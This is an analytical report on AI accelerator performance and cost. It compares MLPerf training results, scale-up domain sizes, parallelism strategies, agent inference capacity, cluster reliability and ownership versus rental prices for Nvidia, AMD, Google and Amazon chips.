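|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 GB200 | 4.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 GB300 | 7.43 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 512 GB300 | 0.40 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 512 GB300 | 17.1 |
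| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | 64 GB300 | 0.67 |

Nvidia's customers, rather than Nvidia itself, carried out the two largest runs. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits the cloud company CoreWeave with the DeepSeek-V3 time and Microsoft Azure with the Llama 3.1 405B time.

At equal system size, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The GB300's rated 4-bit speed is only 1.5 times the GB200's, so rated speed cannot explain the whole gain. Nvidia attributes the gain to more memory, which lets developers split the model among fewer chips, and to a larger power budget. Nvidia's chart comparing the two chips also uses entries from the previous round, so newer software may account for some of the difference.

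AMD (2026) reports that on smaller jobs its MI355X came within 5% of Nvidia's B200 at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B (adapting a finished model to a task) and within 6% at training Llama 3.1 8B. Both companies used 4-bit formats. AMD rates the MI355X at up to 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about a tenth more than the B200, so the MI355X reached a slightly smaller share of its rated speed. Software updates over seven months had made it 19% faster on the first test and 13% faster on the second.

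AMD also submitted its first multi-server results, training FLUX.1 on 64 chips, and Oracle ran the same test on 512 AMD chips. AMD's claim that this matched the scale of Nvidia's largest entry is true only for FLUX.1. Nvidia's customers used 16 times as many chips on the largest language models, and AMD announced no results for those models.

### The November 2026 round

MLCommons released round v6.1 on November 16, 2026, with the first results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 using equal numbers of chips. Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests.

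These gains are far below the 3.5-fold increase in rated 8-bit speed and much closer to the 1.6-fold increase at 16 bits. If both chips did most of the DeepSeek-V3 arithmetic at 8 bits, Rubin's MFU was a little over half the GB300's. Better software will probably narrow the gap, and Nvidia has already reported faster reruns on three of the tests. Counting a Rubin as 3.5 GB300s currently overstates its measured training speed by at least 75%.

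Google (2026) published ten results in the round, some on Ironwood and some on Nvidia GPUs. One was for a new reinforcement learning test, in which a model writes code and learns from the score it gets. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 reports in *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) that Google's 640 Ironwood chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes, and that the chips assigned to training spent less than 3% of the time waiting.

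The results that Nvidia, AMD and Google announced for the two rounds do not include Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend, so they cannot be used to compare those chips with the others.

### What MLPerf can settle

Entrants choose how many chips to use, so the shortest training time doesn't necessarily come from the best chip. In round v5.1, Nvidia listed a best time of 12.5 minutes for FLUX.1 on 1,152 chips. The best time in v6.0 was slower, at 17.1 minutes, but on 512 chips. The later run therefore used 39% less chip time (chips multiplied by minutes).

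Chip time is not a fair score either, because efficiency drops as systems grow. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) reports that CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 systems in 5.54 minutes with 2,048 chips, 3.09 with 4,096 and 2.02 with 8,192. The largest system had four times as many chips as the smallest but was only 2.7 times as fast, so it used 46% more chip time. Some of the loss comes from communication, and some usually comes from the larger batches that big systems need, because a model trained on larger batches often has to see more data before it reaches the target.

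The reinforcement learning test shows how misleading it can be to compare systems of different sizes. An automatically generated summary on Nvidia's page gives a time of 10.44 minutes for 1,024 Rubin chips. That is about 10,700 chip-minutes, against 11,500 for Google's Ironwood entry. The two chips would look nearly equal, even though Ironwood has about a quarter of Rubin's 8-bit rating. But the Rubin system had 60% more chips and may have lost more efficiency because of its size. These two entries don't show how 640 Rubin chips, the same number as in Google's system, would have done. Comparisons at the same size and in the same round, like Nvidia's between Rubin and the GB300, are much more reliable.

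Critics can also point out that makers tune their entries far more than most customers could. Nvidia's gains on DeepSeek-V3 came from specialists who rewrote code for individual steps of one model. Supporters have a fairly good answer to this. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the tests as open-source and peer-reviewed. In an interview in taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show*, CoreWeave executive Shadi Saba praised the results as verifiable and reproducible. Ten AMD partners submitted results on its chips, and their times on the two language models were within 6% of AMD's own. Nvidia puts its improvements into software that customers can download, though a customer with an unusual model will still get less from them.

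A more serious weakness is that MLPerf's runs are so short. At the 6,338 tokens per second that Nvidia reports for each GB300, 8,192 chips would process about 6 billion tokens in 2.02 minutes, while real training runs use trillions. A two-minute test can miss the failures that interrupt a run every few hours, and it shows little about whether a system can sustain its speed for three months. A fair defence of MLPerf is that no maker would pay for a three-month test, and that short runs do capture memory, communication and pipeline losses.

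Differences in number format matter less than they seem to, because every entry in the Closed division has to reach the same quality. If 4-bit arithmetic slowed learning, the extra training needed would count toward the entry's time. But small rounding errors might build up over trillions of tokens, and a short run cannot rule this out.

Makers also decide which tests to enter. Google did not enter Ironwood in the v6.0 round of MLPerf's separate inference tests, and AMD has mostly entered smaller training jobs. Dave Salvator of Nvidia told IEEE Spectrum, in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, that claims about AI performance can resemble the "Wild West" and that MLPerf is an attempt to bring order. Nvidia has an interest in promoting a benchmark it keeps winning, but he is right, because the alternative is mostly makers' own projections under conditions they choose.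 The same article judged AMD to be one generation behind because its MI325X matched Nvidia's older H200 on a fine-tuning test. That was a reasonable inference for fine-tuning, but the result does not show how AMD's chips would perform in a large training run.

### The same model on another maker's chips

Repeating a full training run on another maker's chips avoids several of these problems. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run. Olmo 3 7B is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained on GPUs, publishing its data, code and training records. Google's engineers worked with Ai2 to train it again on TPUs from the same starting weights. The main stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens on Ironwood TPUs, and a shorter second stage ran on the older TPU v5p.

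MFU was 44.5% on Ironwood and 57.4% on the older v5p, but Ironwood was much faster. Google rates the v5p at 459 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it reached about 263 trillion in training. Ironwood reached about 1,027 trillion, or 3.9 times as many, if the engineers measured its MFU against its 16-bit rating, which is five times the v5p's. MFU helps convert a rating into a realistic speed, but it is not a good way to rank chips.

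The run also had problems that rarely occur in MLPerf's short tests. A server failed during the second stage, and the job had to repeat 127 steps. About three-quarters of the way through the main stage, the team lost three-quarters of its chips and continued with the rest. The speed of each remaining chip stayed within 1% of what it had been.

At one point the TPU version seemed to be learning better than Ai2's original. Tests on text outside the training data showed that the apparent improvement was memorization, and revealed a fault in the software that supplied the data. If the engineers had compared only speed and training error, they would have reported a false gain.

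Google's engineers did the tuning on Google's chips, so this was not an independent test, although Ai2's public records make the quality of the result unusually easy to check. Keeping the model identical, however, put Ironwood at a disadvantage that a developer designing for TPUs from the start could avoid. Olmo 3's attention layers have 32 parts (heads) of width 128, while Ironwood's matrix circuits handle blocks of 256 by 256. In a side experiment, the engineers changed the layers to 16 heads of width 256, with the same number of weights and operations. Training ran 12.4% faster, and the model learned equally well over the 120 billion tokens they tested.

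## Should the chip, the rack or the whole cluster be compared?

The right unit to compare depends on the job. For pretraining, where a model learns from a large body of existing text, the number of chips times their speed gives a fair first estimate of performance, even if the chips sit in small groups. Serving a very large model depends much more on the scale-up domain, the group of chips that share the fastest links. Judging who can train the largest model requires comparing whole clusters, including their networks and how often they break down.

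### How developers split a model

*Tensor parallelism* splits each weight matrix across several chips, which must add up their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers. On eight H100s at 16 bits, each chip needs at least 2.4 microseconds of arithmetic per token per layer. Sending its part of the sums takes 0.5 microseconds over NVLink, but 4.6 microseconds over the 50-gigabyte-per-second adapter that connects one server to the next. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the eight-chip server.

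*Expert parallelism* puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts in most layers, which can create 172 kilobytes of traffic per token per layer in the forward pass. Moving that data takes about 0.4 microseconds over an H100's NVLink and 3.4 over the adapter, while the arithmetic takes 0.6 at the chip's rated 8-bit speed. To limit the delay, DeepSeek designed the model so that each token's experts sit in at most four servers.

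*Pipeline parallelism*, which gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, puts much less load on the network. Each token's data passes from one group to the next only once in each direction, and for the Llama model each transfer is 33 kilobytes. However, some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

*Data parallelism* makes several copies of the model, trains each on different text and combines their weight adjustments once per step. Meta ran 128 copies, each on 128 chips. If the adjustments were sent as 16-bit numbers, each chip would send about 12.7 gigabytes per step, which would take a quarter of a second over the adapter. The whole step took about six seconds, and most of the exchange can happen while the chips are computing.

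Pipeline and data parallelism let developers train a huge model on thousands of eight-chip servers. Meta reached an MFU of 41% this way. Mixture-of-experts models gain more from a wider domain because their heaviest traffic can then stay on the fast links.

### What a larger domain adds

Each total in the table is one chip's dense 8-bit rating or memory multiplied by the number of chips in the domain. Speeds are in quadrillions (thousands of trillions) of operations per second.

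| Domain | Chips | 8-bit speed | HBM, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 16 | 0.64 |
| H200 server | 8 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Trainium2 server | 16 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 83 | 6.1 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 360 | 13.8 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 360 | 20.7 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,260 | 20.7 |
| Ironwood, 256 chips | 256 | 1,181 | 49 |
| Ironwood, full pod | 9,216 | 42,523 | 1,769 |

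A GB200 chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but a GB200 domain is 23 times as fast as an H100 domain and has 22 times the memory. Amazon's Trainium2 also looks better by domain than by chip. The chip is slower than an H100, though You, Somala and Edelman (2025) note in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that it has a similar amount of memory. Sixty-four Trainium2 chips have less than a quarter of a GB200 rack's speed but 44% of its memory, so the Amazon system is relatively stronger at holding a large model than at training one. Huawei also makes up for slower chips by joining many of them, 384 in one of its systems.

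A larger domain is not necessarily better. Google's figure of 1,200 gigabytes per second for Ironwood counts both directions, so a chip can send 600, divided among six neighbors. A GB200 can send 900 to any chip in its rack. When every Ironwood sends data to every other, as in expert parallelism, each message uses capacity on every link it crosses. In a cube of 64 chips with wraparound links, the average message crosses three links, which leaves each chip about 200 gigabytes per second. In a cube of 4,096, it crosses twelve and leaves 50, the same rate at which a GB200 can send data to other racks. Google's design suits tensor and data parallelism far better than expert parallelism, because the chips can pass sums around a ring of neighbors. For expert parallelism, a developer can reduce the number of links messages cross by keeping each token's experts within a small part of the pod.

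It is hard to isolate how much a wider domain helps in practice. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis test in which Nvidia's B200 served the DeepSeek R1 model at 941 tokens per second per chip in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, 4.4 times as many. But Wing also reports that AMD's MI355X became 19 times as fast at serving another model between February and May 2026, after three changes to open-source software. Some of the 4.4-fold difference could therefore come from software that suited the rack better.

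Systems from different makers may also run a model differently, which makes them harder to compare. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) calls its test of Ironwood against a GB300 rack "apples to bananas". The Nvidia system ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, while the Google system ran both on the same chips.

### The H100 and the H200

The H200 and the H100 each count as 1 H100e, and Epoch AI puts them in a single class in its data on performance per dollar. But the H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes against 80) and reads it 43% faster, which can raise performance by a few percent or multiply it by almost six, depending on the job.

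The H200's gain over the H100 is usually small in pretraining. If memory delays take up a fifth of an H100's time, the H200's faster memory shortens the run by about 6%. Its extra memory capacity can save more time by reducing recalculation. In Google's PaLM run, recalculation added 25% to the arithmetic, which gives a rough idea of the most a developer could save this way.

Serving is different because a chip's spare memory limits how many users it can serve at once. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. That leaves an H100 with 10 gigabytes for the *KV cache*, the stored record of each user's conversation, which the chip has to read for every new token. An H200 has 71 gigabytes left, so it can serve seven times as many users at once. Reading its full memory takes 29 milliseconds, compared with 24 for the H100, so its total output is nearly six times as high if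 memory reads limit the speed.

Most of this advantage disappears if the operator splits the model across two H100s in the same server. The pair has 90 gigabytes of memory to spare, or 45 per chip, and the H200's lead per chip drops to about 28%, ignoring the time the chips spend communicating. The original factor of six arose because the model barely fit on one H100.

The same thing can happen to a whole server. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in an H100 server. An H200 server holds it with 457 gigabytes left over. The model stores about 70 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, so the leftover memory can hold about 65 conversations of 100,000 tokens each.

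Memory outside the chip package can make up for some of the shortage of HBM. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. They ran 512 coding-agent sessions on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for eight hours at a time. With shared flash storage for old context, the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour as with HBM alone. Without the storage, 60% of its prefill work went into text it had already processed. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but the test shows that HBM capacity is not a hard limit.

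Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and serving, because the model generates much of the text it then learns from. Generation is mostly decode, where the H200 helps most. Suppose generation takes 70% of the time on H100s, and the H200 generates 28% faster and cuts the time for the training steps by 6%. The whole loop then runs about 20% faster, although the H100e score is unchanged. As developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, memory matters more in a training chip.

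### Does the domain limit the size of a model?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on an online forum, argues that the memory in a scale-up domain, a group of chips joined by fast links, affects how large a model a company can sell access to. The chips must read the model's weights again and again, and must produce each token fast enough for users. If the model fills several domains, each request must pass through them in turn. The desired speed therefore limits the number of domains, and their combined memory limits the size of the model.

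Nesov assumes that weights take up half the memory, at 4 bits each, and KV caches fill the rest. His target is 80 tokens per second for each user. He also assumes *speculative decoding*, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, so that each pass yields three tokens. A pass can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds. If a domain needs *T* milliseconds to read all its memory, a pass through *N* domains takes:

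Time per pass = (*N* + 1) × *T* ÷ 2

The request waits for the weights in every domain, which takes *N* × *T* ÷ 2 in total. It also waits for only one *N*th of the caches in each domain, because the other requests are elsewhere in the pipeline, and this adds *T* ÷ 2 in total. For the GB200, *T* is 24 milliseconds, so two racks take 36 milliseconds and meet the target, while three take 48 and miss it. Two racks can hold about 27 trillion weights.

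| System | Year | Time to read memory | Domains | Weight limit, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server | 2024 | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 24 ms | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 36 ms | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 13 ms | 4 | 83 |

These are one author's estimates, and some details are doubtful. The limit falls from the H100 to the H200 and again from the GB200 to the GB300, although each newer chip has more memory and reads it at least as fast. The drops come from the assumption that memory is always full, but an operator could leave the extra memory empty and match the older chip. The limit also depends heavily on the speed target. If the target were 40 tokens per second, five GB200 racks would meet it, and the limit would rise from 27 trillion weights to 69 trillion.

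The twentyfold jump from Nvidia's eight-chip servers to its racks is much more robust, and Nesov used it to explain which developers would gain from training larger models. In late 2025 he guessed that the best Google and Anthropic models had several trillion weights. Google could serve them from Trillium pods with 8 terabytes of memory, and Anthropic from 64-chip Trainium2 systems with 6 terabytes. OpenAI relied mostly on eight-chip Nvidia servers, so he thought it had to keep its main model smaller until it had enough GB200 and GB300 racks, around the middle or end of 2026. His explanation is hard to check because the companies do not publish these model sizes.

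He also expected Nvidia's customers to fall behind again until 2028 or 2029 on models with tens of trillions of weights, because Google was installing Ironwood on a large scale. His later limits, in the table, favor Nvidia more. If two GB200 racks can serve 27 trillion weights at an acceptable speed, a developer without TPUs is in a much better position than he first suggested.

Critics of the argument point out that operators can spread a model's experts over many domains, so that all the domains can work on the same layer at once. DeepSeek did this with V3, whose smallest decoding unit was 320 GPUs in 40 servers. Nesov replies that every layer then needs two exchanges over the slower network. V3 has 61 layers, so if each exchange takes 100 microseconds, the exchanges take about 12 milliseconds in total, a third of his time limit. This delay is significant but not prohibitive, and better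 networks would reduce it.

Nvidia's own results fit a soft limit on model size better than a hard one. In a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, Nvidia reports up to 15 times as much throughput per megawatt for a GB300 rack as for an eight-chip H200 server. Nvidia also reports a greater advantage for the rack with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Both models exceed Nesov's limit for the H200, yet the H200 server can still run the smaller one, though with much lower throughput per megawatt. Nvidia chose the most favorable points for its "up to" figures, and the GB300's 4-bit circuits also contribute, so domain size explains only part of the difference.

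The argument is much weaker for pretraining, because the text already exists, no user is waiting for the next token, and a developer can fill a long pipeline with many pieces of a batch. A company with only eight-chip servers could pretrain a model with 10 trillion weights and then find it too expensive to offer widely. It would also have trouble with reinforcement learning. Slow generation is more tolerable there than with paying users, but it reduces the number of training steps that fit into a few months.

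### An index for agent workloads

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index uses a chip's arithmetic speed, memory and links to estimate how much of a fixed agent workload the chip can handle, in GB300 equivalents. Memory capacity matters for agent workloads because it determines how many requests can share each reading of the weights, and the links determine how well a group of chips can pool their memory.

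Agents put an unusual load on memory. In the recorded coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. At 70 kilobytes per token, the history of one such request would take up about 10 gigabytes, and a chip might have to read all of it to generate each new token.

According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The index also rates a GB300 in a 72-chip rack at about 1.9 times a B300, which has the same silicon but works in groups of eight. If both ratios describe the same workload, the larger group accounts for a factor of about 1.9 and the chip for about 13. Much of the chip's factor probably comes from memory. A GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, so when a model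 nearly fills an H100, moving it to a GB300 increases the space left for caches by far more than a factor of 3.6.

This difference explains why the world's capacity for agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6 times. Li reached that result in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by combining the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. The average unit of computing speed therefore became about 77% more useful for agents. Suppose there were only two kinds of chip, GB300 racks made up 38% of the world's computing speed at the start of the year, and all new chips were GB300s. A 2.6-fold rise in speed would then give a 4.6-fold rise in agent capacity. The real stock also includes TPUs, Trainium and other chips, but the shift toward large domains with more memory has a similar effect.

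The index uses modeled performance, so measured results are a useful check. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports first results of 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 rack and 1.4 for the H200. That 41-fold difference is larger than Epoch AI's estimate, even though the H200 is a better chip than the H100. But an H200 server that handles only 11 agents is close to its limit, so a slightly smaller model or a looser speed target could change the ratio a lot.

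The number of simultaneous users can change the result just as much. In a November 2026 MLCommons test that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens per second for five simultaneous requests and 48,929 for 1,536. Total output was 61 times as high, but each user's speed fell from 161 tokens per second to 32. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agent jobs also vary substantially in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity. A single index can describe the average agent job, but it should not replace the 8-bit rating as a measure of pretraining capacity.

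### Comparing whole clusters

In Epoch AI's dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the computing performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew roughly 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a leading system has about ten times as many chips after five years, and a single network has to connect them all.

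Larger domains make that network simpler. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 domains, while the same number of GB200s has about 1,390, each a rack, and the same number of Ironwoods has 11, each a pod. The links between domains also often differ in capacity. Meta's Llama 3 cluster connected GPUs at full speed within groups of 3,072, but the layer above had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all GPUs to communicate across groups at full speed. This was workable because Meta's software sent the heaviest traffic over the shortest routes. A cluster's total rated speed doesn't account for such bottlenecks.

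Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails at the same rate, a cluster with six times as many chips stops six times as often. Meta's 16,000 H100s had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, which would mean one every 30 minutes for 100,000 chips. The share of time left for useful work is roughly:

Useful share = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + recovery time)

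The cluster of 100,000 chips does useful work 75% of the time if recovery takes ten minutes, and 94% if it takes two. At Meta's failure rate, 80,000 chips that recover in two minutes would therefore get slightly more done than 100,000 that take ten.

A failure can do more damage in a wide domain, because one broken chip or switch may disrupt the work of the whole group. An operator who keeps 8 of the 72 chips in each GB200 rack as spares gives up 11% of the cluster's rated speed. Google builds its pods from blocks of 64 chips with optical switches between them, so it can replace a faulty block with a spare without moving any cables.

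## What does the same computing power cost in money and electricity?

The same rated speed can cost one company four times as much as another. In 2026, one H100e costs Google about $0.44 an hour on its own Ironwood chips, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, while a small customer who rents an H100 pays $1.78 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Part of the gap comes from differences between the chips, but much of it is profit for the companies between the factory and the user. Electricity is a small part of either bill, but some developers can't get more of it in time, so they should still choose their chips based on how much electricity they use.

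### Four prices and who pays them

A chip's *production cost* covers its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. For the B200, the memory costs $2,900, the packaging $1,100 and the silicon that does the arithmetic less than $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. This estimate excludes the surrounding server and rack.

The *sale price* adds the designer's profit. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin on the B200 at about 80%, which implies a price of roughly $32,000, or five times the production cost. Google and Amazon pay more than production cost but less than a normal sale price for their in-house chips, because manufacturing partners such as Broadcom typically take a lower margin than Nvidia.

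*Total cost of ownership* (TCO) is a chip's purchase price spread over its working life, plus the cost of electricity, the building, networking and finance. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball put the cost of an H100 server at about $250,000 for a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), including its share of network and storage. That is $31,250 per chip, or $0.89 an hour over four years. They used a total cost of $1.42 an hour, which would leave about $0.53 for finance, electricity and the building.

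The *rental price*, which a tenant pays the owner, depends heavily on the contract. In August 2025, most H100s rented for $2.00 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.50 to $2.00 on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On a three-year contract, the price was about $1.30. The difference between one chip's on-demand rate and another's three-year rate therefore mostly reflects the contract terms.

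Meta buys most of its chips and bears their total cost of ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic have mainly rented from cloud partners, which own virtually all the chips the two companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Smaller customers pay more. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs $1.17 an hour for a hyperscaler, $1.55 for a neocloud (a smaller company that specializes in renting out AI chips) and $1.78 at retail.

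Anthropic's 2025 deal for a million Ironwood chips shows how the price of a chip differs between buying and renting. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, and rent the other 600,000 from Google for $42 billion, or $70,000 each. At the paper's estimated rent of $1.60 an hour, $70,000 pays for five years. The rent also covers power, the building, financing and Google's profit, so only part of the $45,000 difference is profit.

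### Performance per dollar since 2023

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much rated performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The study covered 24 chips and measured performance in TPP, which multiplies speed by bit width:

Performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The average weights each chip by its share of spending. If buyers spend $9 billion on a chip that scores 1 and $1 billion on a chip that scores 5, the average is 1.4. A cheap chip that few companies can get therefore has little effect on the result.

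Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. But it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the spending went to the H100, whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Some also went to the H20, a slowed-down chip Nvidia made for China, which offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. For a company buying in a particular quarter, whether a new generation has just arrived matters more than the 49% trend.

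Using TPP as the measure of performance also raises the recent growth. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the GB200 scores 1.76 and the GB300 2.33 in late 2025, which implies prices of about $37,000 and $42,000. The GB300 is faster only at 4 bits, so a developer who trains at 8 bits would pay 13% more for the same rated speed. If the GB300 were counted at its 8-bit rating, the average for the last quarter of 2025 would be about 18% lower.

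Google's Trillium and Amazon's Trainium2 stand out with scores of 5.88 and 4.38, largely because Epoch AI used a different kind of price for them. Google and Amazon did not sell these chips, so the study used what the two companies paid to have them made, about $4,100 for Trillium and $4,000 for Trainium2 by the same calculation. Nvidia's figures use the sale price, which includes its margin. At its production cost of $6,400, a B200 would score about 9, higher than both. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because Trillium's cost includes Broadcom's profit.

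Epoch AI acknowledges that its method makes TPUs and Trainium look better than they would to an outside buyer. The method is still right for measuring how much computing power Google gets from its own budget, but an outside buyer would need to know Google's markup. At a price of about $13,700, more than three times its cost, a Trillium would have the same score as a GB200. At 8-bit floating point, where Trillium runs at half its integer rating, that price would be about $6,900.

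Epoch AI priced only the chip or module, using one representative price for each product (three for the H100). Including the cost of servers and networks changes the price ratios between chips somewhat. Patel and Nishball's figure of $3.9 million for a complete GB200 rack comes to $54,000 per chip, 1.7 times the H100's $31,250. For the chips alone, the ratio is 1.4.

### The H100 against the GB200, rented and owned

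SemiAnalysis's rental surveys found that in August 2025 an H100 rented for about $1.30 an hour and a GB200 for about $3.30. A GB200 has the rated speed of 2.53 H100s, so either chip cost about $1.30 an hour per H100 equivalent (H100e).

The comparison is very different for owners. For July 2026, SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* lists owner costs of $1.17 an hour for the H100 and $1.86 for the GB200. The GB200 therefore costs $0.74 an hour per H100e, 37% less than the H100. The table also includes Nvidia's GB300 and SemiAnalysis's 2026 retail rates of $4.00 an hour for the GB200 and $5.00 for the GB300.

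| Dollars per H100e-hour | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year rent, August 2025 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Retail rent, 2026 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| Owner's cost, July 2026 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The eleven months between the surveys explain little of the GB200's advantage for owners. Patel and Nishball had already put its TCO at about 1.6 times the H100's in August 2025, the month of the rental survey, and the July 2026 figures give the same ratio. The advantage arises because TCO depends on the cost of the hardware, while rent depends on what the chip is worth to a tenant, who will pay about 2.5 times as much for a chip that does 2.5 times the work. The owner of a GB200 therefore keeps much of the benefit of the newer design as profit.

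An owner who has paid for H100s may accept any rent that covers the running costs. This probably explains why the three-year rent of $1.30 was below Patel and Nishball's owner cost of $1.42 in the same month. Rents also depend on the date. Rents on one-year H100 contracts fell by more than 40% between late 2023 and October 2025, but by May 2026 they had risen 40% from that low, as SemiAnalysis reported.

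The cost of a fixed amount of training is the hourly price divided by the speed the chip actually reaches. The newer chip therefore saves money only if its speed advantage is larger than its price ratio:

Break-even speed advantage = $1.86 ÷ $1.17 = 1.6

The GB200's rated performance is 2.53 times the H100's, so an owner can save money with it even at a considerably lower MFU. If an H100 trains at an MFU of 39.5%, as in the 8-bit GPT-3 test of December 2024, a GB200 breaks even at about 25%. At August 2025 rents, a tenant breaks even only if the GB200 does 2.54 times as much work as the H100, so it has to match the H100's MFU.

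Many early GB200 systems would have failed the tenant's test. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that nobody had completed a very large training run on GB200 racks, and that the copper connections inside them remained unreliable even after long testing. If a GB200 cluster matched the H100's MFU but lost an extra 20% of its time to faults, its real advantage would be 2.0, enough for an owner but not for a tenant. Lost engineering time would add to the cost for both.

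Software also changes the cost of training on the same chip. At $1.42 an hour, the 8-bit GPT-3 test cost 72 cents per million tokens with Nvidia's January 2024 software and 54 cents with its December 2024 software. Training on the original 300 billion tokens would have cost $218,000 at the start of the year and $162,000 at the end. These figures cover one successful run and leave out experiments, failures and salaries.

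### Ironwood's cost advantage

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that an Ironwood's total cost of ownership was about 44% lower for Google than a GB200's. Ironwood's rated 8-bit speed is 8% lower, so the saving per unit of rated speed is about 39%. For an outside customer who rents from Google, Patel and colleagues estimated an hourly cost up to 30% below the GB200's, which is a saving of up to 24% per unit of rated speed.

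The 30% figure compares the rent Google charges with the cost of owning a GB200, so it suits a company that would otherwise buy Nvidia racks. For a company that would otherwise rent, the relevant comparison is between $1.60 and the GB200's three-year rental rate of $3.30, which makes Ironwood about half the price. But the $1.60 is an estimate for Anthropic, a very large customer, and Patel and colleagues had heard of higher prices for others.

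All of these numbers come from a cost model built on estimated component prices, margins and finance terms. The model's training results also depend on an assumed MFU. Patel and colleagues took 30% as typical for a GB300 and calculated the MFU at which Anthropic's rented Ironwoods would cost the same per useful operation. Their rent is 59% of the GB300's hourly cost, and their rated speed is 92% of the GB300's:

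Break-even MFU = 30% × 0.59 ÷ 0.92 = 19%

They expected Anthropic to reach 40% utilization on TPUs, which would make its training computation 52% cheaper than on GB300s. About a third of that saving comes from assuming that Anthropic would use TPUs more efficiently than a typical developer uses GPUs. If both chips reached 30% utilization, the saving would be 36%.

There is a reasonable case for the higher figure. Nvidia calculates its ratings from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even briefly, and power limits keep the chip below that speed under heavy load. Hopper chips such as the H100 reached about 80% of their rating in tests designed to get the most out of the matrix circuits, and Blackwell chips reached between 70% and 80%. Google had less reason to inflate its ratings, because it built TPUs mostly for itself. However, outside customers don't get Google's best internal software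 tools. Anthropic can make up for that with its own compiler engineers, some of whom came from Google, but a small laboratory may not be able to.

The 44.5% that Google's engineers later reached with Olmo 3 suggests that 40% is realistic for experts, though not necessarily for a new tenant.

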